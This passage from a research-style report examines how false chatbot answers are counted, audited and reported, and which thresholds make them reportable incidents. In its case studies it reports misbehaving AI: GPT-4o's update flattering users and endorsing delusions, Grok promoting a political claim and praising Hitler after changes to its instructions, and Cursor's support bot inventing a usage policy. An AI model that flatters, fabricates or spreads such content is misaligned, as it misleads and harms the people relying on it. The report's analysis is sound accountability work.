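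### One falsehood, 50 companies, 10,000 people

Suppose 10,000 people use one model through 50 companies' products, get the false answer that they cannot claim a refund, and give up. This could count as one incident because there is one fault, as 50 because 50 companies gave the answer, or as 10,000 because each customer lost money separately. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases as an open problem.

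The AIID would probably list between zero and a few dozen incidents. If a journalist exposed the whole fault, editors could create one incident and attach later articles and lawsuits to it. If separate reports described customers of different companies, editors could record each as its own incident or as a "variant", a distinct event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Atherton and McGregor discourage editors from creating records just to raise the count, so the AIID would not list 10,000 incidents. If the only source was a study that estimated the number of wrong answers without identifying any particular case, the AIID would list an issue but no incident.

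An editor can recognise a variant only if they know that both cases involve the same system. Customers seldom know which model a shop's chatbot uses, and editors are not supposed to guess. Editors could therefore record ten reports about ten shops as ten unconnected incidents, and a researcher would be unable to see that they shared a cause.

The OECD's definition includes a "series of events", so the whole episode could be one incident. In practice, the monitor counts groups of news articles. Software finds the ten existing events with summaries most similar to a new event's, and a language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as a separate event. One national news story would produce one incident, but local stories about the same customers could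 produce many if they were spread over several months.

AIAAIC's definition does not mention a series of events. It describes a "sudden" event that becomes public, which fits the day the fault reached the news better than it fits thousands of quiet conversations over a year, so AIAAIC seems most likely to record one entry.

None of these totals would show how many people were affected. Recording all three numbers (one fault, 50 companies and 10,000 people) would be more useful than arguing about which is correct. The AIID's rules sensibly require harm, however large the numbers are. For example, thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline do not make an incident unless the outage has serious consequences. But once there is harm, the number of victims is among the first things a regulator would want to know.

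### Why the counts cannot give a rate

The databases miss most incidents, even those their own rules cover. In October 2026, Damien Charlotin's database of invented legal material listed 2,184 court cases, about three-quarters as many as the 2,872 incidents of every kind that Allmendinger and colleagues found in the AIID and AIAAIC combined. Nearly all of those court cases should qualify for the AIID, because someone had filed the false material. Charlotin can find them because judges publish decisions, which doesn't happen when a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline.

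Press coverage also determines which cases the databases include. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reports to be overrepresented. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents. This partly reflects how many people use their products, but a false answer from Google is also much more newsworthy than the same answer from a small insurer.

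Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where press-based incident records can be compared with mandatory ones. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AIID's incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had at most four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123, and allowing for delays in news coverage did not raise it much.

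The researchers then used each series to judge what phase the risk was in, such as rare or rapidly expanding. The two judgments matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, which indicates almost no agreement beyond chance. The AIID does not aim to include every minor collision, so its lower count is unsurprising, but the weak correlation means that its rises and falls were also unreliable. Counts of false answers may well be even less reliable, because false answers are harder to notice than crashes.

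The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how often someone reports the harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that researchers must separate these factors to tell whether a risk is growing. Suppose recorded incidents involving false medical answers rise from 50 to 100 in a year, while the number of medical conversations triples. The rate of harm per conversation has fallen by a third if the share of incidents that reach the news stayed the same, and by two-thirds if that share doubled.

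For self-driving cars, researchers can divide the number of incidents by the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of AIID incidents was roughly flat while the number per million miles appeared to fall, though the decline was not statistically significant. For false medical answers, researchers would need to divide by the number of medical conversations, which usually only the companies that run the chatbots know.

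*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* proposes a more modest use of the databases: estimating separately whether harm and AI use are rising or falling. The paper tests this approach on chatbots and self-harm and concludes that even today's imperfect public data allowed a meaningful analysis. The approach should work best for harms that journalists consistently cover, such as suicides. It will work much less well for wrong refund deadlines, which rarely make the news.

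## Audits and experiments on how often AI answers mislead people

Incident databases cannot show how often false answers cause harm. Researchers can estimate this by asking chatbots many questions and checking the answers, or by observing what people do with the answers they get. Setting a threshold based on the number of people harmed requires both measurements, because a chatbot that gets one drug dose in a thousand wrong could kill people, while one that gets one film date in ten wrong may hurt nobody.

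### From false answers to people harmed

A simple formula connects the two measurements:

people harmed = answers × share false × share relied on × share of those harmed

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers and 1% of them, or 10,000, are false. If people act on 20% of those, 2,000 people rely on a false answer. If 0.5% of those people are harmed, that is 10 people.

| Change to the example | People harmed |
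|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 3% of answers are false instead of 1% | 30 |
| People act on 50% of false answers instead of 20% | 25 |
| 5% of those who rely on a false answer are harmed instead of 0.5% | 100 |
| The chatbot gives 10 million answers instead of 1 million | 100 |

The uncertainties in the three percentages also multiply. If each percentage could be three times too high or too low, the true number could be anywhere from zero or one to 270 people.

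The factors can also affect each other. If a developer halves the error rate, users may trust the chatbot more and check it less. If the share relied on then doubles from 20% to 40%, the number of people harmed would stay at 10. The last factor should exclude anyone who would have suffered the same harm without the chatbot, because the draft EU guidance requires that the harm would not otherwise have occurred.

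### Audits of news and voting answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits of chatbots in public use. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

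The 45% figure covers much more than false answers, although it is often taken for the share of answers that were false. Sourcing problems, such as a cited page that did not support the claim, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Only 20% had significant problems with accuracy, so using 45% in the formula instead of 20% would more than double the estimate of people harmed. The questions also asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users do, and the journalists judged how the chatbots treated their employers' work.

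The rate depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The BBC had run a smaller audit a few months earlier. Among the answers the BBC evaluated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Developers have updated the chatbots many times since those figures were collected.

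A more recent audit, on the US midterm elections, tested seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it, and McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, covered it for NPR the day before the vote. The researchers took common election questions word for word from Google's autocomplete.

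Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for instance by causing them to miss a deadline or go on the wrong day. The second figure is a measure of materiality, and it suggests that roughly four in ten of the faulty answers contained an error that could matter to someone trying to vote.

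In one test, Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the replies NPR received. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit answered that it had compared this interface with the public website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections.

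Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because voters use the finished product, not the developer interface. The nonprofit's comparison weakens the objection, though that comparison was internal. Anyone who wants to base a threshold on such a rate would need to test the product the public uses.

Other election audits held answers to a stricter standard and found higher failure rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. Incomplete answers are worth counting because a missing step can keep someone from voting, just as a wrong date can. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots on addresses in every US county. The chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides, 48% of which did not give the address's congressional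 district. One ChatGPT guide listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist.

None of these audits followed a real voter, so they cannot show whether anyone missed the election because of a chatbot.

### Audits of health answers

In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 short descriptions of patients. They asked each model ten times per patient to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care, which gave 9,900 answers. The best model's answers matched two physicians' solution 74% of the time. Newer models were not more accurate overall, although reasoning models got better at recognising patients who could look after themselves.

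A single figure such as a 26% error rate counts all mistakes equally, but the direction of the error matters a great deal. Sending someone with a cold to hospital wastes an evening, whereas telling someone with a heart attack to rest could be fatal.

The way researchers ask questions also affects the result, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues about health chatbots that advise people how urgently they need care. An earlier study by Zada and colleagues used open-ended and incomplete questions like those real patients ask, and evaluators rated only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers correct. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review that describes the study, points out that Zada and colleagues did not measure misdiagnoses or delays in treatment. Their result is evidence that the answers could mislead people, but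 it doesn't show that the answers injured anyone.

### What people do with the answers

Surveys give some idea of how far people rely on chatbots. BBC research cited by the EBU found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, notes that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. But what people tell a survey may differ from what they do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, found that studies of whether people follow the advice mostly recorded whether they intended to.

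*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, led by researchers at Oxford, that observed people's decisions directly. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website.

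When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. The comparison group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

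Part of the problem was that users often described their symptoms incompletely, as they did at the start of 16 of 30 sampled conversations. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model, but users often left it out of their final answer.

Users were also poor at separating good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of those were correct. Of the conditions users then listed, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. This is a concern for any company that relies on its customers to notice false answers.

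The trial is less useful for estimating how many people a chatbot harms. Most chatbot users chose the wrong level of care, but so did most participants without a chatbot, so many of the chatbot users would probably have chosen wrongly anyway. A real incident might look like one pair of conversations from the trial, in which two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The researchers could recognise the second answer as dangerous because they had written the case and knew the diagnosis.

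Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best available. Newer models' greater medical knowledge may help users less than expected. In the study, the models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which people using them scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced participants with a model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. A developer that tested only with exams or simulated patients would have missed most of the problem.

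Experiments published later in 2026 also found that people, including those with professional training, accept false answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with help from a model. Their invitations did not mention that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The help made the doctors more accurate overall but also led them to rely on false answers.

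Tools that both correct and cause errors are awkward for a reporting law. If a tool corrects 30 diagnoses and spoils 5, a hospital has good reason to keep using it, but the 5 patients may still have suffered serious incidents despite the 30 corrections.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) asked 314 participants six hard questions about films. Those who could consult an AI tool were far less likely to decline to answer. A second study, with 310 participants, used AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. In a later version, participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% sure. The AI still made people less willing to decline.

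The stakes in an experiment, such as losing ten cents over a film, can be much lower than those of taking the wrong medicine. Experimenters also often choose questions that people cannot easily answer alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used two-choice questions on which 90 students had averaged 47% in a preliminary test, slightly worse than guessing. Hard questions are useful for studying trust, but people probably rely on AI more when answering them than a customer would when asking about something familiar.

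### Whether warnings help

One participant in the Oxford trial explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". If confident wording encourages reliance, less confident wording might reduce it. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024), one of the experiments that *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares. They asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine, with or without an expression of uncertainty.

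Answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to agree with the system and more likely to reach the correct answer, though they still accepted some false answers. Impersonal wording, such as "it's unclear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant, so small differences in phrasing may matter.

In the example with 10 people harmed, a warning that cut reliance on false answers from 20% to 15% would prevent harm to two or three of them, but only if it appeared next to the false answers. Models state false answers confidently, and a permanent notice that a chatbot can make mistakes does not help users identify which answer to doubt. The experiment by Kim and colleagues is therefore better evidence for specific warnings than for the general notice under most chat windows.

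A warning can also make people distrust correct answers. Researchers can check for this by varying accuracy and stated certainty separately, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Participants saw correct and incorrect fact-checks, each with high or low certainty, and chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. A good warning would prompt people to do more research mainly when the verdict was wrong.

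### When a false answer is expected

Audits measure errors but not harm, and experiments measure reliance in artificial settings. Neither can identify the person whose injury a company would have to report. A company might calculate that its chatbot probably harmed 10 people last month and still not know who they were or what they had asked. A reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of a serious incident might then never start.

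Error rates also affect what counts as a malfunction. A provider that knows 1% of its system's answers are false expects about 10,000 false answers in every million, so it learns nothing new about the system from one more. On one view, only a departure from the usual rate shows that the system has malfunctioned. Similarly, makers of medical devices in the EU must report a significant rise in minor incidents.

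This approach works only if the provider checks enough answers. Suppose it reviews 500 a month and investigates if it finds at least 10 false ones. If the usual error rate is 1%, it would expect to find 5, and chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 3% of months. But if the error rate doubled to 2%, the provider would still find fewer than 10 in nearly half of all months. With 5,000 answers a month, it would expect 50 false ones at the old rate and 100 at the new one, and would almost certainly detect the change.

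An average error rate can also hide a consistent error. A rate of 1% might mean that the system occasionally gets any question wrong, or that it always gives the same wrong dose for one medicine and is right about everything else. The second fault is much more dangerous to people who take that medicine, and an engineer could probably fix it. A single complaint can therefore reveal a real malfunction even when the overall rate is normal. Asking the same question repeatedly, as Kopka and colleagues did, helps distinguish consistent errors from occasional ones.

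The main objection to relying on expected rates is that it excuses predictable harm. At the rates in the first example, a chatbot that gives 100 million answers a month would harm 1,000 people a month, and its provider would have nothing to report as long as the number stayed steady. The rule would also favour worse products, because a provider whose error rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2% would have to report the change, while a competitor with a constant 5% would not. In most areas of law, knowing that a product will injure people makes a company's position worse.

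A defender of the approach could reply that reports exist to tell authorities something new, and that a regulator who already knows the error rate learns little from another example. This argument is fairly convincing for wrong opening hours or small refunds, but much weaker for deaths and serious injuries, because an error rate does not show how many people relied on the answers or what happened to them. The draft EU guidance also does not exempt expected errors.

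The argument also depends on the expected rate being reliable. The Oxford trial suggests that a provider's own tests can badly underestimate how often real users go wrong. The dispute over Claude's voting answers shows that a company and an outside tester may disagree about what they are measuring.

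## How companies detect, grade and disclose false outputs

A company can know its chatbot's error rate without knowing which answers were false. It often learns of a particular false answer from a person, because monitoring software is mostly designed to detect technical failures or forbidden content, and a false answer may involve neither. The company then decides whether to treat the answer as an incident, usually using a scale it does not publish.

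### How false answers come to light

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists ways the company may detect a safety incident: automated monitoring, employees, user feedback such as support tickets, reviews of activity on and off its platform, and contact from regulators or the press. Lawsuits are another way, though claimants have often complained to the company first, as the Munich publisher did with Google.

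Automated checks usually come in layers. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen questions and answers as they pass, slower programs that re-examine flagged conversations, and periodic reviews of stored logs. These checks look mainly for harmful content or breaches of the developer's rules. A wrong refund deadline is harder to detect than a request for help with a weapon, because it looks just like a correct one.

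A deployer can check some facts automatically. For example, a bank could extract every fee from its chatbot's answers and compare it with the current price list. This would catch a wrong fee, but not a false statement about something that isn't on the list.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The 38.3% figure is weaker evidence about false answers than it seems, because the reports came from engineers as well as customers.

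Probably only a minority of the incidents concerned what a model had told someone. In a smaller sample of severe cases, 10.7% involved poor-quality answers and 3.8% faulty content filters, while about half involved slow or failing services and 36% failed deployments. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, which may help explain why monitors missed so much.

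One of Microsoft's monitors raised an alarm if more than 4% of requests failed within an hour. A chatbot could give every user the wrong drug dose without triggering it, because each request would technically succeed. Chen and colleagues note that users often report invalid answers, but don't give a separate percentage for those reports. The records also can't show how many false answers nobody noticed.

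Reports from people take more work to resolve. Engineers had to reassign 14.3% of them to another team, compared with 9.3% of reports from automated monitors. A strange answer can come from a faulty chip, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse of the service, so a shop that complains to its model's developer cannot assume the model was at fault.

### What developers call an incident

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI (*Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*). OpenAI told the institute that it had internal response plans with thresholds for escalating an incident.

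California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish more. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the commitments they publish under it are binding, and a company that breaks its own can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the law concerns catastrophic risk, and Anthropic describes its framework in those terms.

OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation is the closest category to false outputs, but it means strategically distorting people's behaviour, as in election interference. An unintended error about a dose or a refund fits none of the four categories.

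OpenAI also has an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan with a broader scope. Staff use it to decide whether an event is an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. They then consider separately whether any law requires a report. A dangerous dose might therefore count as an incident inside OpenAI even if no authority hears of it. Outsiders cannot tell how severe OpenAI would consider it, because the company has not published its severity scale.

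The company also makes this decision internally. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its work to other groups. It is unclear whether this changed how OpenAI grades false answers. Employees who disagree with a decision can use OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which asks them to speak up about serious health or safety risks to customers and lets them do so anonymously.

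Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety frameworks of 11 developers:

| Practice | Clearly described | Vague | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Ways for employees to escalate concerns | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing problems in other firms' products | 2 | 0 | 9 |

These figures describe public documents, and a company may do more than it publishes. The last row matters most when one model misinforms customers of 50 shops. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly addressed that item. Microsoft offers its business customers monitoring tools, and NVIDIA uses watermarks, which show where a text came from but not whether it is true.

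In China, by contrast, rules from 2023 require developers to remove unlawful AI-generated content, adjust the model and report the incident to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. An unlawful answer might therefore be reportable even if it injured no one, though a false answer that broke no law would not clearly be. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it could restore an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours and had a named incident commander.

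### What standards ask for, and what deployers can see

OpenAI cites two general standards as influences on its approach. One is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Organisations that follow it should monitor systems after release, collect feedback from users, and tell the people affected about incidents and errors. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists false outputs as a risk under the name "confabulation".

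The other is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that companies can be certified against. It asks an organisation to give outsiders a way to report harmful effects and to plan how it will tell users about incidents. Neither standard sets a level of harm above which a false answer becomes an incident, so two certified companies could grade the same wrong dose quite differently.

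Deployers tend to focus on individual decisions more than developers do. The White House's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to apply stricter safeguards when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must monitor such systems, train the people who oversee them and offer a way to appeal the decisions.

If a benefits agency's system misreads a claimant's income and the agency rejects her claim, her appeal could reveal the false output, and the agency could search for other claimants affected. The model's developer would have no comparable source of information. But a chatbot that only gives her the wrong appeal deadline might fall outside the stricter rules, because no official based a decision on its answer.

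A hospital or bank can detect false AI outputs with systems it had before it used AI. A hospital's safety reports can record that a nurse noticed an allergy had been left out, and a bank's complaints department may notice that several customers were quoted the same wrong fee. Both need a way to mark that AI was involved, or nobody will connect the cases.

### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

A model can mislead people by agreeing with them too readily. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

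OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update reached all users on Friday 25 April and that by Sunday the company could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. OpenAI says it changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday started a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on several changes that had each looked useful on its own. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

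Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement. Its other test results looked good and a small group of users liked the update, so it went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision.

According to the same post, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress, not to stop a launch, and it promised to treat hallucinations as a possible reason to block one. Soon afterwards, it opened a public page with test results. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* says the page includes hallucination rates, which can help people compare models but do not identify anyone harmed by a false answer.

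OpenAI's first statement, on 29 April, was much shorter than its second. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found the first thin but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The company published both after users had complained and, as Willison notes, journalists had started asking questions.

No AI reporting law required either statement, because the EU's duty for the most capable models did not begin until August 2025 and California's until January 2026. Even if the EU duty had applied, OpenAI would have had to report only if it suspected that the update had led to one of the listed harms. OpenAI's post discusses risks to mental health but does not mention any user who was injured.

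### xAI's explanations for Grok

In May 2025 Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on X. Computer scientist Jen Golbeck tested it with a photo from a dog show, and it raised the same topic (AP in Newsday, 2025). Chatbot answers normally vary, so she concluded from the near-identical replies that someone had written the subject into Grok's instructions.

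Her conclusion was largely right. xAI said an "unauthorized modification" at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the employee who made the change had bypassed its review process. The company promised extra checks and began publishing Grok's instructions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* adds that xAI had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, and that someone had deleted many of the replies.

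xAI's explanation did not identify the employee or give a motive, and outsiders could not check who had made the change. Grok had also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible. In February, xAI had blamed an employee for instructions that censored criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

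Two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's longer explanation. An update on the night of 7 July had brought back old instructions that told Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The instructions were active for 16 hours. xAI tested them piece by piece to find the lines responsible, then removed those lines.

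This account is more useful because it includes the wording at fault. It also shows the limits of the May fix, which focused on stopping employees from changing instructions without review. In July, a software update reintroduced the faulty instructions by another route. xAI could hardly have kept the failure secret, because the offensive posts were public and Turkey had blocked some of Grok's content, according to Maginative (2025).

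Neither explanation responded to an AI reporting duty, since the EU's did not yet apply. Today a lawyer could argue that the July posts infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights. That argument would be harder to make about the replies about South Africa, which were misleading mainly because they promoted a contested political claim in answer to unrelated questions.

### Cursor's invented policy

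In April 2025, the support bot at Cursor, a much smaller company, made a plainly false statement when it invented a one-device policy. The bot was answering a user who had asked why switching devices logged people out, and its email was signed "Sam".

*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the user's posts on Reddit and Hacker News led others to cancel their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, then replied on Reddit that the answer was incorrect. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes him saying a recent security change might have caused the logouts. eWeek adds that the company offered a refund and started labelling AI replies.

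Truell explained what might have caused the logouts, but he didn't say why the bot had invented a reason for them or how many people had received the same answer. A search of the company's support emails might have shown how many.

The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1039* because of the reported cancellations. No AI law required Anysphere to report it, and the EU's and California's current reporting duties wouldn't either, since a cancelled subscription is far less serious than the harms they list. AI law also didn't require Who Gives A Crap to make the correction it issued to its toilet-paper price in 2026.

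### Why companies disclose or stay silent

OpenAI, xAI and Anysphere all explained errors that the public had already seen. Companies choose what to publish, so these cases cannot show how often firms find a false answer privately and say nothing, or whether the published causes were complete.

Staying silent about a false output can cost a company less than disclosing it. Suppose a chatbot gives 5,000 customers the wrong refund deadline and each loses €30. If the company tells them all, it owes €150,000. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the mistake becomes public and costs €1 million in refunds, legal fees and lost business, so the expected cost is €100,000. At a 20% chance, the expected cost would be €200,000, and disclosure would be cheaper.

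A detailed explanation can also help someone sue. US federal evidence rules normally stop a claimant from using a later repair to prove negligence. This would give some protection to OpenAI's decision to restore the old model, but might not protect its statement that it had launched the update despite testers' doubts. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer a short apology to an account that other developers could learn from.

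Staying silent about a known error carries its own legal risk. If internal messages show that the company knew about the error while it kept advertising the product as reliable, a claimant could present the silence as concealment. Knowledge of a specific falsehood also matters in defamation cases. The risk is greatest when many employees know about the error, because any of them might report it.

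Insurance may make companies either more or less likely to disclose false outputs. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI. One applies to the part of a general liability policy that normally pays for defamation claims. If a chatbot made a false accusation, a business with that exclusion would have to pay any resulting claim itself, unless another policy covered it.

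A business whose liability insurance excludes AI has a stronger reason to test its chatbot but a weaker one to tell anybody about a mistake. Liability policies commonly require policyholders to notify the insurer promptly of events that could lead to a claim. With AI excluded, the business has less to gain from giving that notice, and the insurer may never see the pattern of mistakes across its policyholders.

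### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

Regulators can ask for records that companies have chosen not to publish. On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios first reported (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Walker had linked the investigation to scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents (2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*).

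Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites Axios's source as saying that each FTC demand runs to more than 50 pages and seeks documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It also reports that the FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and to question executives.

OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

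The incidents behind the investigation seem to mainly involve security, so the investigation may reveal little about ordinary false answers. But the FTC could still use the marketing materials it requested. If a company advertised its chatbot as reliable for medical questions while its own records showed that the chatbot had repeatedly recommended dangerous doses, the FTC could argue that the advertising was deceptive. The public might not see those records, because the FTC normally keeps material from such demands confidential unless it uses it in a case.

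## Proposed reporting criteria, applied to one case

Companies rarely publish the scales they use to grade false outputs, but researchers have published several proposals that anyone can test on a case. The proposals differ on how serious an event must be to be reportable, and applying them to the same wrong chatbot answer would give very different results.

### Criteria, thresholds and triggers

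The most detailed proposal, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* by Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), sets out in full the criteria behind the ten-incident stress test described earlier. The criteria are meant to identify incidents that one country cannot handle alone, so they should be harder to meet than the criteria for mandatory reporting to a national authority. An incident can lead to international escalation, an alert that shares information or offers help, or no action.

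A criterion is a question about the incident, such as how many people lost money. A threshold is the answer at which action is required, such as 1,000 people. Gomez and colleagues fix the criteria but let the thresholds vary, so a cautious regulator and a relaxed one could assess an incident in the same way but set different thresholds.

The framework has three triggers, or conditions that escalate an incident before anyone is known to have been harmed: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights; and a developer's inability to correct or shut down its system. An ordinary false answer meets none of them, so its treatment depends on the framework's other questions, which are whether AI helped cause the event, whether similar events share its cause, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders, whether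 it is permanent, and whether a near miss revealed a weakness that other systems may have.

The framework rates severity from negligible to catastrophic, using the five-level scale in the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. An incident escalates if any one type of harm reaches level 4, "severe". That level falls in the wide gap between the EU's undefined "serious" harm and California's threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion. The framework also considers spread and permanence, so a moderate harm can escalate if it is moving between countries or cannot be undone.

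The scale did not work well for every harm in the test. Grok had produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. According to one passage of the paper, the severity test caught this case once the images were assessed together. According to another, the harm was at level 3 in several categories, and the case was escalated because the harm had spread across borders. The second account is more worrying because it means several substantial harms never add up to a severe one. The scale also gave no extra weight to the children among the victims.

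Gomez and colleagues also object to legal thresholds that a developer cannot test with its own data. Before a developer could detect an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", someone would have to list the obligations, decide what infringes each one and find signs of it in the developer's records. Serious harm to health is simpler, but a developer usually cannot see what happened to a user after the conversation ended.

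One proposed remedy is to agree on measurable proxies in advance and test them on real incidents. For false medical answers, a proxy might be the number of users who were shown a recommended dose above the safe maximum. A developer could count these users, but the count would measure exposure rather than injury. It would be a good reason to investigate, but it should not replace the legal test.

Any threshold also depends on the definition of an incident, and Wei and Heim do not suggest that their own definition is ready to apply as it stands.

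### What a report should contain

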